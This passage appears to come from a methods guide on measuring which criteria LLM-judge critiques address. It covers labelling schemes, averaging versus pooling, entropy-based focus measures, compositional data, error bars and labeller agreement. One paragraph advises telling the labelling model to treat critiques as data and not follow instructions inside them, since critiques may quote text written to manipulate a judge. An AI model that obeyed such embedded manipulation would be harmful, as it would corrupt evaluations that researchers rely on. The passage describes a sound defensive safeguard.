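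EnGRICH improved both verdicts and critiques. The judge built on Qwen3-4B averaged 69.2% across seven benchmarks, compared with 65.9% for the same model trained only on correct verdicts and 66.3% for the best competing method. The Gemma3-12B judge averaged 70.3%, compared with 67.4% for verdict-only training, the strongest alternative. Li and colleagues then used the Gemma judges to train other models. The model trained with the EnGRICH judge did best on all three tests, which covered instruction following, general helpfulness and creative writing.

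To see what the critique score contributed, they removed it from the reward and kept the rest of the method.

| Judge | F1 against human critiques | Correct verdicts with an unreliable critique |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, full method | 18.2% | 28.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, no critique score | 14.5% | 34.2% |
| Gemma3-12B, full method | 19.4% | 17.1% |
| Gemma3-12B, no critique score | 15.0% | 25.8% |

The F1 figures use only cases where every judge in the comparison chose correctly, so a judge can't gain from getting easier cases right. In the last column, a critique counts as unreliable if its main arguments have an F1 of 0.5 or less against the human arguments. The critiques were about as long as those from the competing methods, so the gains don't simply come from writing more.

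An F1 below 20% is partly due to the formula, which penalizes claims that don't match the human's. A critique that makes all four of the human's points among twelve claims scores only 50%. The scores are therefore better for comparing judges than for measuring how good any one judge is. They also depend on GPT-5.5 at every step, from the checklist to the matching, so any systematic misreading by that model would affect all of them.

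Li and colleagues didn't sort the claims by criterion, but a researcher could do so by running the same extraction and then labelling each claim. The extraction also requires an exact quote from the critique for every claim, which shows how much text the claim takes up.

### When one sentence needs two labels

A sentence needs two labels either because it contains two claims or because it contains one claim that concerns two criteria.

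When a sentence makes two claims, its words can usually be divided between them. In RRM-32B's sentence about car detailing, "It doesn't add unnecessary information but covers all necessary steps", the five words before "but" are about relevance and the other five are about completeness, so each criterion gets half the sentence. Words that belong to both claims, like a shared subject, can go to whichever claim comes first. This rule is slightly arbitrary, but that makes little difference as long as it applies to every judge.

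A single claim about two criteria can't be divided in this way. "The misplaced decimal point turns a safe dose into a lethal one" concerns both accuracy and safety, and no part of it concerns only one. The simplest solution is to assign half of the claim's tokens to each criterion, which keeps the total at 100%. A researcher can instead always give priority to one criterion, such as safety, but many claims about accuracy in medical cases will then be counted as safety.

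Another option is to count all the tokens towards both criteria. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* reports that annotation schemes for reasoning steps routinely allow several labels per step. Zhu and colleagues had their labeller consider one criterion at a time, so the same word could be relevant to several. The figures can then add up to more than 100%, so they are no longer shares of a whole. A figure such as "40% of the text touches on safety" is useful, but it shouldn't be compared with one from a study that allowed only one label per sentence.

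### Instructions for the labeller

A labelling prompt needs to define each category and give examples, or the labeller will apply its own definition of terms like "clarity". The most useful examples are close to the boundary between categories. For instance, "Turning to clarity, both answers get the date right" mentions clarity but evaluates accuracy.

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how language models refuse requests, has a prompt of this kind. It defines four sorts of reason for a refusal and gives a two-step procedure for choosing between them. One rule separates stock phrases like "As an AI" from actual reasons, and another covers refusals that offer several competing reasons. The prompt also contains 25 examples that people had labelled in a preliminary round. The researchers kept these apart from the 100 cases they later used for checking, because testing a labeller on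 examples from its own prompt would overstate its accuracy. The labeller can also record uncertainty in a notes field. If many notes concern the same two categories, their definitions probably need work.

Each label should come with an exact quotation from the critique. A program can then check that the quoted words appear in the text and count their tokens. The check prevents the labeller from inventing claims or improving weak ones unnoticed. Quotations can overlap or leave gaps, so the program should also check that it has counted every word exactly once.

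The prompt should state that the critique is data and that the labeller must not follow instructions inside it, as the prompts in EnGRICH do. Critiques contain a lot of text that resembles instructions. They discuss which answer to choose, repeat parts of the user's request, and sometimes quote responses written to manipulate a judge. A labeller that takes this text as instructions may start evaluating the responses or answer the user's question.

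Some information is best withheld. The extraction prompt in EnGRICH leaves out three things.

- **The judge's identity.** A labeller that knows which judge the researchers built, or which one has a better reputation, may interpret ambiguous sentences in its favour. Removing the name doesn't fully solve this if the judges use different formats. BR-RM's fixed headings would identify it immediately.
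- **The correct choice.** If the labeller knows that Answer B lost because of a factual error, it may read "B is the weaker answer" as a comment on accuracy. It might also drop claims that it knows to be false, although a mistaken claim about accuracy is still about accuracy.
- **Human critiques of the same responses.** A labeller that has seen a person's reasons will tend to find them in vague sentences, which makes the judge appear to agree with people more than it does.

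The judge's own verdict can cause a similar problem, because the labeller might infer from it a reason that the judge never gave. The extraction prompt in EnGRICH forbids this. MetaCritic receives the critique with the verdict removed.

It is less clear whether to show the labeller the two responses. The labeller needs some context, because "Line 4 fails" could be about code, a calculation or the metre of a poem. But a labeller that sees the responses can also make its own assessment of what is wrong with line 4. Showing only the user's request is a reasonable compromise when the critiques make sense without the responses.

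The researcher must also decide whether to ask about all the criteria at once or each one separately. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compares both arrangements, but for judges rather than labellers. Asking about all the criteria together makes the labeller choose between neighbouring categories, which is necessary for calculating shares. Separate questions allow several labels but require more labelling work. If the criteria appear in one list, shuffling their order between critiques makes sense in case the labeller favours those near the top. The same paper shuffles the two options in each pair for a similar reason.

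### One critique labelled two ways

In this invented case, a user asks how long it takes to travel 200 km at 80 km/h and wants the answer in one sentence. The judge writes:

> The user wants the travel time for 200 km at 80 km/h, in one sentence. Dividing 200 by 80 gives 2.5 hours, or 2 hours 30 minutes. Answer A gives the right time but ignores the one-sentence limit and buries the figure in a long paragraph. Answer B keeps to one sentence and is easy to read, but its figure of 2 hours 50 minutes is wrong. Answer A also has a friendlier tone. Overall, Answer A is clearly better.

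Suppose a critique has 80 words and the list has four criteria (accuracy, instruction adherence, clarity and tone). One labeller must put each sentence under a single criterion, so it puts a mixed sentence under the criterion that most of the sentence's words address. A second labeller divides the sentences into claims and has separate labels for restatement, working and verdict.

| Sentence | Words | Label by sentence | Labels by claim, with words |
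|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | Instruction adherence | Restatement 15 |
| 2 | 12 | Accuracy | Working 12 |
| 3 | 19 | Clarity | Accuracy 6, instruction adherence 5, clarity 8 |
| 4 | 21 | Accuracy | Instruction adherence 6, clarity 5, accuracy 10 |
| 5 | 7 | Tone | Tone 7 |
| 6 | 6 | Accuracy | Verdict 6 |

None of the first labeller's options fits sentence 1 or 6 well. The labeller puts sentence 1, which restates the task, under instruction adherence because it mentions the limit. It puts sentence 6, the verdict, under accuracy, but this label is a guess.

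The next table shows the resulting shares and two variations. One keeps a single label per sentence but leaves out sentences 1, 2 and 6. The other uses the seven claims but counts them equally, whatever their length. Some columns add up to 101% because of rounding.

| Criterion | By sentence, all 80 words | By sentence, without 1, 2 and 6 | By claim, in words | By claim, each counted once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
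| Accuracy | 49% | 45% | 34% | 29% |
| Instruction adherence | 19% | 0% | 23% | 29% |
| Clarity | 24% | 40% | 28% | 29% |
| Tone | 9% | 15% | 15% | 14% |

Instruction adherence changes the most. The judge evaluates both answers on it, but it never has the most words in any of the evaluating sentences, so its share drops to zero once the restated task is removed. The 19% in the first column comes entirely from the restated task, which evaluates nothing, so its closeness to the 23% in the third column is a coincidence.

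Accuracy's share falls from 49% to 34% when the labelling changes from sentences to claims. Much of that drop is due to the 12-word calculation in sentence 2. If the second labeller had counted it as accuracy, the share would be 47%.

The label for "Buries the figure in a long paragraph" is also open to dispute. The phrase is a complaint about clarity, but the user had also asked to avoid a long paragraph. Dividing its words equally between the two criteria would raise instruction adherence from 23% to 32% and lower clarity from 28% to 19%, putting instruction adherence ahead of clarity.

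## Turning labels into allocations and averaging them

Once each part of a critique has a label, computing an allocation takes only division and averaging, but different ways of doing this can give very different figures for the same labels.

Let $t_{ik}$ be the number of tokens in critique $i$ that the labeller put under criterion $k$, and let $T_i$ be the total for that critique over all criteria. The share of critique $i$ that goes to criterion $k$ is

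$$s_{ik} = \frac{t_{ik}}{T_i}$$

and the averaged allocation over $n$ critiques is

$$\bar{s}_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_{ik}$$

Restatements and bare verdicts don't count towards $T_i$ unless the researcher treats them as categories of their own. If a critique contains nothing else, its total is zero and its shares are undefined, so the researcher has to leave it out and should report how many critiques were left out for this reason. Language models split text into tokens differently, so it is best to count every judge's text with the same tokenizer.

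### Averaging shares or pooling tokens

The alternative is to pool the text of all the critiques and compute a single share:

$$p_k = \frac{\sum_i t_{ik}}{\sum_i T_i}$$

Suppose a judge writes three critiques, and the third is much longer than the others.

| Critique | Labelled tokens | Tokens on accuracy | Share on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| 2 | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| 3 | 800 | 160 | 20% |

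The mean share is 53%, but the pooled share is 300 out of 1,000 tokens, or 30%. Pooling weights each critique by its length, so the third critique has 80% of the weight. The gap between the two figures is

$$p_k - \bar{s}_k = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(T_i, s_{ik})}{\bar{T}}$$

where $\bar{T}$ is the average length and Cov is the covariance, which is negative here because the longest critique has the lowest share. If length is unrelated to how much of a critique is about accuracy, the two methods agree.

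For a criterion such as accuracy, the mean share measures how much of the critique is about accuracy in an average case, while the pooled share measures how much of all the text the judge wrote is about accuracy. The mean share is usually the better description of how a judge evaluates, because each case produces one verdict however long the critique is. The pooled share is better for working out where the judge's computation goes.

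In *Towards a new crown indicator*, Waltman, van Eck and colleagues (2010) faced the same choice between pooling and averaging when they compared research groups by citations. Because some fields cite more than others, they compared each paper's citations with the number expected in its field. In an invented example, pooling put group A ahead of group B by 1.67 to 1.53, while averaging the papers' ratios put B ahead by 1.70 to 1.50. They then divided both the actual and expected citations in one subfield by four. This reversed the pooled ranking, although neither group's performance relative to its field had changed. A judge's pooled shares could change in the same way if it started writing longer critiques of code, even if it still divided each critique among the criteria in the same proportions.

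Waltman and colleagues preferred averaging for their purpose, but they hold that pooling is sometimes right. The right way to calculate income per head in the European Union, for example, is to divide total income by total population, because an unweighted average of the national figures would count a small country as much as a large one.

Giving long texts more weight can also make sense. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, originally averaged the training loss within each response, so every response counted equally. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source training system, switched to equal weight per token because the original method did not effectively penalize undesirable patterns in long responses. A developer worried about a judge's behavior in its longest critiques has a similar reason to also compute the pooled share.

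Published figures use both methods. Jiao and colleagues averaged the percentages from individual cases. In *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2025) labelled 410,991 sentences that 15 models wrote while solving 100 mathematics problems. The labels are kinds of reasoning step, such as reading the problem or verifying a result, rather than evaluation criteria, but the arithmetic is the same. Each category's percentage equals its average token count divided by the average total, so the percentages are pooled shares.

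Neither figure is necessarily close to the share in any single critique. In the three-critique example, the mean is 53%, but the closest critique has 60% and another has only 20%. The statistician Udny Yule called the two kinds of summary a "ratio of averages" and an "average of ratios". *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (2015) warns that an average of ratios is misleading unless the ratios are reasonably similar. A histogram of the shares shows how similar they are.

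### Tokens, sentences and mentions

A researcher can also count sentences instead of tokens, or record only whether the critique mentions a criterion. These are the results for the five-sentence critique about cooked chicken from the first section.

| Criterion | Share of words | Share of sentences | Mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 48% | 40% | Yes |
| Completeness | 24% | 20% | Yes |
| Factual accuracy | 16% | 20% | Yes |
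| Tone | 12% | 20% | Yes |

Token shares are the most detailed, but quotations can inflate them. If a judge quotes a 60-token line of code before explaining that it fails, the implementation criterion gets 60 tokens that contain no evaluation. Sentence shares reduce that problem, but they count "Both answers are friendly in tone" as much as a long argument about a missing step. They also depend on punctuation, since a judge that writes in short bullet points produces more units than one that joins the same points with semicolons.

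A criterion's mention rate is the proportion of critiques that contain any text about it. Unlike shares, the rates for different criteria don't have to add up to 100%. The mention rate tends to rise with critique length, because longer critiques have more room for passing remarks. It is also sensitive to labeling errors, since a single wrong label can create a mention.

Mention rates are most useful alongside shares. If $m_k$ is the mention rate and $a_k$ is the average share among the critiques that mention criterion $k$, then

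$$\bar{s}_k = m_k \, a_k$$

An averaged share of 10% for safety could come from a judge that devotes a tenth of every critique to safety, or from one that writes only about safety in one critique out of ten and never mentions it in the rest. The first judge may be going through a checklist, while the second may be responding to the one dangerous request.

### Why a broad average does not prove diffuse critiques

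The same ambiguity affects claims about focus. Suppose one critique is entirely about accuracy and another is entirely about clarity. Their average allocation is 50% accuracy and 50% clarity, the same as if the judge had split each critique evenly between the two. Judgment diffusion is a hypothesis about what happens within a critique, so testing it requires measuring how concentrated each critique is, which the average doesn't show.

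Ecologists have a suitable measure because they need to describe how diverse a community of species is. It starts from entropy, which here measures how uncertain we would be about the criterion of a token picked at random from the critique. The effective number of criteria is the exponential of the entropy:

$$H_i = -\sum_k s_{ik} \ln s_{ik}, \qquad D_i = e^{H_i}$$

Criteria with no text add nothing to the sum. The effective number is how many equally discussed criteria would give the same entropy. A critique divided evenly among four criteria has an effective number of 4, and one about a single criterion has an effective number of 1. A critique with shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% has an effective number of about 2.6.

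*Entropy and diversity* (Jost, 2006) explains why entropy should not be reported as the amount of diversity. A community of 16 equally common species is twice as diverse as one with eight, but their entropies are 4 and 3 bits. Taking the base-2 exponential of each entropy restores the two-to-one ratio.

Other effective numbers, known as Hill numbers, differ in how much influence they give to rare categories. The simplest counts the categories present, which gives 4 for the critique with shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%. Another, $1/\sum_k s_{ik}^2$, gives 1.9 because the largest share dominates the sum. The exponential of entropy falls between them and favours neither rare nor common categories. According to *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (2019), it is also the only such measure that satisfies the usual requirements and separates cleanly into diversity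 within and between groups.

A study of critiques needs that separation. In the example with two critiques, each critique addresses a single criterion, so it has an entropy of 0 and an effective number of 1. The two criteria are different, so the averaged allocation has an entropy of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, and an effective number of 2.

With more critiques, the figure for a typical critique and the figure for the averaged allocation are

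$$D_{\text{within}} = \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i H_i\right), \qquad D_{\text{overall}} = \exp\!\left(-\sum_k \bar{s}_k \ln \bar{s}_k\right)$$

Jost warns against averaging the effective numbers directly, because the result can exceed the overall figure, which would mean that the parts were more diverse than the whole. Averaging the entropies first and then taking the exponential prevents this. The ratio $D_{\text{overall}}/D_{\text{within}}$ is 1 if every critique has the same allocation, and it rises as the allocations become more different.

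The within figure can never exceed the overall one, so a concentrated average means that the critiques behind it were typically at least as concentrated. A broad average, however, can come from either focused or diffuse critiques. The averages in the BR-RM study are therefore better evidence that BR-RM's critiques were focused than that RRM-32B's were diffuse. To find out whether RRM-32B's critiques were diffuse, Jiao and colleagues would need to compute the effective number for each one before averaging.

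Biologists have found that the range of a population's diet can change differently from the ranges of its individuals' diets. Bolnick, Ingram and colleagues (2010), in *Ecological release from interspecific competition leads to decoupled changes*, mention a species of wasp that hunts at least six genera of spiders, although each wasp hunts only one or two. In their own experiment, they put stickleback, a small fish, in lake enclosures with or without competing species. Without competing trout, the stickleback population ate a wider range of prey, but individual fish did not; their diets only became more different from one another. Without competing sculpin, the population's range stayed the same because individual diets became broader but also more alike. Anyone who looked only at the population's range would have misread both results. A new prompt or training method could change a judge's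 critiques in either of these ways.

Short critiques look focused by chance. If each unit has one label, a critique with three labelled units can't address more than three criteria. Suppose each critique has three units of equal length, which fall at random on four equally common criteria regardless of the case. $D_{\text{within}}$ would then be about 2.2, even though the overall figure is 4. A judge could therefore seem more focused than another only because its critiques are shorter.

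Bolnick and colleagues dealt with the equivalent problem, since a fish with little in its stomach also looks like a specialist. They simulated fish that all sampled prey at random from the same distribution, then checked whether the real diets differed more than the simulated ones. For critiques, a researcher can repeatedly shuffle the labels among all the critiques, keeping the number of units in each critique fixed, and recompute $D_{\text{within}}$ after each shuffle. If the real value is clearly below the shuffled values, the judge concentrates on particular criteria in particular cases.

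An effective number also depends on how finely the list divides each subject. Splitting every category in half doubles the effective number, so it is comparable only between studies that use the same list.

### When one share rises, the others fall

The shares of a critique add up to 100%, so none of them can change alone. Suppose a judge writes 100 tokens on accuracy and 100 on clarity. After a change to its prompt, it writes the same 200 tokens and adds 200 on safety. Clarity's share falls from 50% to 25%, and anyone who sees only the shares might wrongly conclude that the new prompt made the judge write less about clarity.

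Statisticians call data of this kind compositional. Gloor, Macklaim and colleagues (2017), in *Microbiome Datasets Are Compositional*, use tigers and ladybugs to explain the problem. If some ladybugs fly into a forest, the number of tigers doesn't change. But if the forest had a fixed number of slots, all full, each new ladybug would displace a tiger or another ladybug. DNA sequencing machines work like the second forest, because they return a limited number of readings and don't show how many bacteria were in the original sample.

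Absolute counts are easier to obtain for critiques than for bacteria, because a researcher who has computed the shares already has the token counts and only needs to report them. Li, Fan and colleagues report both shares and counts, and their results show why this is worthwhile. They compared a small reasoning model with versions of it that other researchers had trained to reason more briefly, including L1 and one by Arora and Zanette.

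| Version | Reading the problem | Verification | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.2% (414 tokens) | 11.4% (1,131 tokens) | 9,897 tokens |
| L1 | 9.3% (227 tokens) | 7.0% (170 tokens) | 2,437 tokens |
| Arora and Zanette | 5.1% (272 tokens) | 9.9% (528 tokens) | 5,312 tokens |

In L1, the number of tokens that restate or read the problem fell by almost half, but their share of the text more than doubled, only because everything else shrank faster. In Arora and Zanette's version, the share for verification changed little, but the model wrote less than half as much verification text. Shares measure the balance between activities, but token counts are needed to measure how much of each the model did.

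Fixed totals also distort correlations. With two criteria, the correlation between their shares is always −1. With four criteria that behave alike, the correlation between any two shares is −1/3, even if the judge decides how much to write on each independently. *Compositional data analysis* (2021) gives the example of national budgets, where the correlation between the shares for health and education changes if other items are added to the table. So a negative correlation between the shares for accuracy and clarity is not evidence that the judge trades one for the other.

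The standard remedy is to analyse ratios between categories. In the safety example, the ratio of accuracy to clarity is 1 before and after the change, which correctly shows that the judge treats those two as it did before. Analysts usually take the logarithm of the ratio so that it doesn't matter which category comes first. If one critique has three times as much text on accuracy as on clarity and another has a third as much, the plain ratios average 1.67, which wrongly suggests that accuracy dominates. The logarithms average 0, which corresponds to equal amounts.

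Log-ratios are undefined when a category is empty, and most critiques leave some criteria out. Gloor and colleagues recommend established methods for replacing or estimating zeros, and *The chiPower transformation* (2022) proposes a method that handles them directly. Replacement often makes sense for sequencing data because the machine may have missed a rare species. In a critique, a zero usually means that the judge wrote nothing on the criterion. Any replacement is then arbitrary, and the choice can have a large effect. If a judge writes 400 tokens on accuracy and none on clarity, replacing the zero with 1 gives a log-ratio of 6.0, while replacing it with 0.1 gives 8.3. It seems better to report how often the judge mentions each criterion, and to use log-ratios only for critiques that discuss both criteria being compared.

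*A critical comparison of handling zeros in high-dimensional compositional count data* (2026) goes further and regards conventional methods as unsuitable for compositional data in general. The warning is well founded for correlations and for conclusions about absolute amounts. But a mean share is still meaningful, and a difference of 20 points between two judges is easier to understand than a difference in log-ratios. If one judge has 20 points more than another on accuracy, it must have 20 points less on everything else combined, so the two differences are a single finding.

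### How precise an average is

An averaged allocation would differ somewhat if it came from another sample of cases. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends treating the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger set. The standard error of a mean share is then the standard deviation of the shares divided by $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of cases. If the shares for clarity average 25% with a standard deviation of 15 points over 100 cases, the standard error is 1.5 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 22% to 28%.

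Counting every token as a separate observation would be a serious mistake, because tokens in one critique are not independent. A judge that has started a sentence about clarity will probably finish it. If those 100 critiques contain 50,000 tokens, the formula for a simple proportion gives a standard error of 0.2 points, more than seven times too small. Miller found a similar effect in a reading test with several questions on each passage, where the correct standard error was about three times the naive one. Pairs of responses to the same request are not independent either, so the analysis should keep them together.

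The bootstrap is the simplest way to get a confidence interval for pooled shares and effective numbers. A program draws $n$ cases at random from the original $n$, with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. It recomputes the statistic and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results gives an approximate confidence interval. In the example with three critiques, one draw might contain critique 1 once and critique 3 twice. The mean share would then be 40% and the pooled share 24%. (Three cases are far too few for a real interval.) The program must draw whole cases, not individual sentences. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) likewise resamples whole questions instead of individual paraphrases of them.

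Judges usually write a different critique each time they evaluate a case, so a researcher may want several critiques per case. These should be averaged within each case first, and then across cases. If $\sigma_b$ is the standard deviation between cases, $\sigma_w$ the standard deviation between critiques of the same case, and $m$ the number of critiques per case, the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{m}\right)}$$

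With 100 cases, $\sigma_b = 20$ points and $\sigma_w = 15$ points, one critique per case gives a standard error of 2.5 points. Labelling 400 critiques instead reduces it to 2.1 points with four critiques for each of the 100 cases, or to 1.25 points with one critique for each of 400 cases. Adding new cases, if they are available, is therefore better than adding critiques per case.

Repeated critiques of a case can also show whether the judge addresses the same criteria each time. This requires computing the entropy of each critique before averaging over the repeats. Otherwise, a judge that writes only about accuracy on one run and only about clarity on the next will look as if it covered both each time.

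None of these intervals accounts for errors by the labeller. If the labeller regularly mistakes completeness for clarity, adding cases will narrow the intervals but won't correct the error.

### Comparing two judges

Two judges being compared should evaluate the same cases. For each case, we subtract one judge's share from the other's, then average the differences. Both judges are likely to write more about accuracy when a response contains an obvious error, and the subtraction cancels this shared variation. The standard error of the mean difference is the standard deviation of the differences divided by $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of cases.

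Suppose each judge's shares have a standard deviation of 20 points over 100 cases, and the two judges' shares have a correlation of 0.5. If we ignore the pairing, the standard error of the difference is 2.8 points. Accounting for the pairing reduces it to 2.0 points, the same reduction we would get by doubling the number of cases. To preserve the pairing in a bootstrap, the program draws each case together with both judges' critiques.

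Repeated critiques are more valuable in a paired comparison, because pairing removes much of the variation between cases but not the random variation between runs. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured both kinds of variation for many pairs of language models and found that the random variation was typically larger. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, the smallest difference in accuracy that an unpaired comparison could detect was about 11 points. Pairing reduced this to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging over repeated answers reduced it to between 2 and 4. These figures are for test scores. Nobody has shown that allocations behave the same way, but a small pilot with repeated critiques would show whether they do.

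A useful check is to compare a judge with itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes such a null test, comparing two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. At the usual 5% threshold, about one in twenty of these comparisons will appear significant by chance. If many more do, the analysis probably understates the random variation. The paper also sets in advance how small a difference must be to count as equivalence. This matters when a researcher wants to show that a new judge has the same priorities as the old one, because a comparison with too few cases will also show no significant difference.

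Testing many criteria also produces false alarms. Eight criteria and four types of task give 32 comparisons, and at the 5% threshold we would expect one or two to appear significant even if the judges were identical. The researcher should choose the main comparisons beforehand or correct for the number of tests. The calculations are routine, and *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language-model evaluations, implements methods that are decades old.

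### Results by type of task

Averages over different kinds of task can mislead even when all the numbers are right. In this invented example, two judges each evaluate 50 chat cases and 50 code cases. The percentages show how much of each critique addresses accuracy, with the critique's length in brackets.

| Judge | Chat | Code | Mean share | Pooled share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% (100 tokens) | 30% (900 tokens) | 55% | 35% |
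| B | 70% (500 tokens) | 20% (500 tokens) | 45% | 45% |

Judge A gives accuracy a larger share than Judge B on both types of task, but B has the larger pooled share because most of A's text is about code, where A's share for accuracy is low. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. *When Numbers Mislead Us* (2025) traces the paradox to the mistaken intuition that an overall ratio must be the average of the ratios in its parts. Mean shares avoid the reversal here because both judges evaluated the same mix of cases. If A had evaluated mostly code and B mostly chat, the mean shares could have reversed too.

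The type of task can matter more than the choice of model. Li, Fan and colleagues also labelled answers to grade-school mathematics problems, which are much easier than the olympiad problems in their main test. Verification made up 11% of the text from the reasoning version of Qwen3-32B on the olympiad problems and 56% on the easier ones. For DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, the share fell slightly, from 10% to 8%. The two models were therefore nearly 48 points apart on the easier problems, despite looking almost the same on the olympiad problems.

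Reports should therefore give results separately for each type of task, with the number of cases. If a developer needs a single figure, that figure should be weighted by the mix of tasks the judge will face, using the same mix for every judge. For a training run with 90% code and 10% chat, accuracy's mean share in the invented example would be 35% for Judge A and 25% for Judge B, instead of 55% and 45%.

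## Checking the automated labeller

An averaged allocation can only be as good as the labels it is based on. The standard check is to have people label a sample of the same text and compare their labels with the model's. Jiao and colleagues did not report this check for the BR-RM study.

### How to run the check

The researcher draws critiques at random, with enough from each judge and each type of task to report results for each separately. Whole critiques are better than isolated sentences because they let people read each sentence in context and let the researcher compare shares as well as individual labels.

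At least two people label the sample independently, using the same definitions as the model. They should not see the model's labels, each other's labels or the judge's name. Hiding the model's labels matters most, because a person who sees a plausible label may accept it, and the check then measures how plausible the labels look.

The researcher first compares the two people's labels with each other. If two careful readers can't agree on which sentences are about relevance, the model has no settled answer to match, and the researcher needs a clearer definition or a merged category, not a stronger model. Once agreement is good enough, the two people settle their remaining differences, perhaps with a third reader, and the result becomes the reference for judging the model. The researcher should also keep each person's original labels, because they show how closely one person matches another.

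The model's labels are then compared with the reference separately for each criterion and judge. If the labeller extracts claims before labelling them, people should work from the original critique, because they can't notice a missing claim if they see only the extracted ones.

A random sample may contain too few sentences about a rare criterion to measure the labeller's success rate precisely. If 5% of sentences address a criterion, a random sample of 300 will include about 15 of them. If the labeller finds 12 of the 15, its success rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 93%. To narrow the interval, the researcher can add sentences that are likely to concern the criterion, including some that the labeller labelled as something else, and then weight them down to their true frequency.

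### Raw agreement and chance

Percent agreement, the proportion of units that get the same label from both labellers, is easy to understand, but it can be high by chance when one label is much more common than the others. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a language model checked 51,583 rubric items for mathematics problems and accepted 98% of them as valid. Two of the researchers annotated 100 items themselves and agreed with the model on 92%. If they had accepted 94 of the 100 and the model had accepted 98, with no relation between the items each side rejected, they would still have agreed on about 92%. The figure therefore doesn't show that the model can recognise a bad item.

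Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement we would expect if the two labellers chose labels independently, each using every label as often as it actually did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

Precision and recall show whether the labeller tends to miss sentences about a criterion or wrongly include others, which neither of the earlier statistics does. Recall is the proportion of sentences about a criterion that the labeller finds. Precision is the proportion of sentences the labeller puts under the criterion that belong there.

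A made-up example shows how the measures relate. Of 1,000 sentences, 900 are about accuracy, and the labeller finds 90% of these, or 810. It leaves 80% of the other 100 out of the category and labels the remaining 20 as accuracy. Agreement is therefore 890 out of 1,000, or 89%. Since the labeller calls 83% of the sentences accuracy, chance agreement is 0.90 × 0.83 + 0.10 × 0.17, or 76.4%. Kappa is about 0.53.

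The next table shows results for the same labeller on less common criteria. In every row, the labeller finds 90% of the relevant sentences and excludes 80% of the others.

| True share of sentences | Measured share | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23.5% | 80.5% | 0.25 | 0.74 | 19% |
| 50% | 55% | 85% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 82% |
| 90% | 83% | 89% | 0.53 | 0.86 | 98% |

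Kappa is highest in the middle row, although raw agreement is higher in the last one. When nearly every sentence has the same answer, chance alone produces a lot of agreement, so a few errors lower kappa sharply. This prevalence problem affects very common criteria as well as rare ones.

AC1, a statistic devised by Kilem Gwet, estimates chance agreement differently from kappa and so stays high when one answer dominates. It is a useful supplement, but it can make a poor labeller look good. In the first row, AC1 is 0.74 even though four out of five of the positive labels for the criterion are wrong and the measured share is almost five times the true one. Kappa, at 0.25, better reflects these errors. The safest practice is to publish the four underlying counts (found, missed, wrongly added, correctly left out) so that readers can compute any of these statistics.

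Papers often describe kappa values using a scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, which calls 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". These labels are a convention and aren't based on how much error is acceptable when measuring a particular share.

### Concrete criteria and vague ones

How well a labeller does depends heavily on the criterion. The most detailed evidence comes from *The Human-Authorship Halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2026), a study of how language models judge literary style. Haverals and Martin took 30 styles from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one story about a bus passenger in 99 styles, and had 14 models write their own versions. The same models then judged which of two versions, Queneau's or a model's, fitted the style better, and briefly explained each choice.

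Every judge saw each pair of texts once with the correct authorship labels and once with the labels swapped, which produced 5,846 pairs of explanations. Haverals and Martin read several hundred explanations and drew up six criteria, any number of which could apply to the same explanation. The coders had to quote evidence for each criterion and record whether the judge praised or criticised each text on it. They didn't know which authorship labels the judge had seen.

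Two researchers independently coded 98 of the pairs (196 explanations). Three models (GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) then coded all 5,846 pairs, and a criterion counted as present if at least two of them marked it. The table gives the majority vote's precision and recall, measured against the criteria that both researchers marked.

| Criterion | People: agreement | People: kappa | Models: kappa | Models: AC1 | Precision | Recall |
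|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal constraints | 86% | .71 | .70 | .82 | .92 | .88 |
| Word choice and sound | 96% | .71 | .62 | .90 | .98 | .97 |
| Clarity | 87% | .70 | .64 | .72 | .83 | .90 |
| Genre fit | 75% | .49 | .40 | .43 | .67 | .90 |
| Naturalness of voice | 71% | .34 | .48 | .56 | .38 | .93 |
| Novelty | 74% | .27 | .47 | .85 | .77 | 1.00 |

Agreement was highest for criteria tied to something visible in the explanation, such as a syllable count or a quoted word. Word choice also shows the prevalence problem. Nearly every explanation mentions it, so the models' kappa is only .62 although their AC1 is .90. Prevalence doesn't explain the low kappa for genre fit, which is neither rare nor universal. Its AC1 is also low, so the models did disagree about when a judge was appealing to the norms of a genre.

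Haverals and Martin attribute the two people's low kappas for naturalness and novelty partly to how rarely those criteria appear. Rarity does contribute, but the two people also often disagreed. Both marked naturalness in 26 explanations, while only one did in about 57, roughly twice as many.

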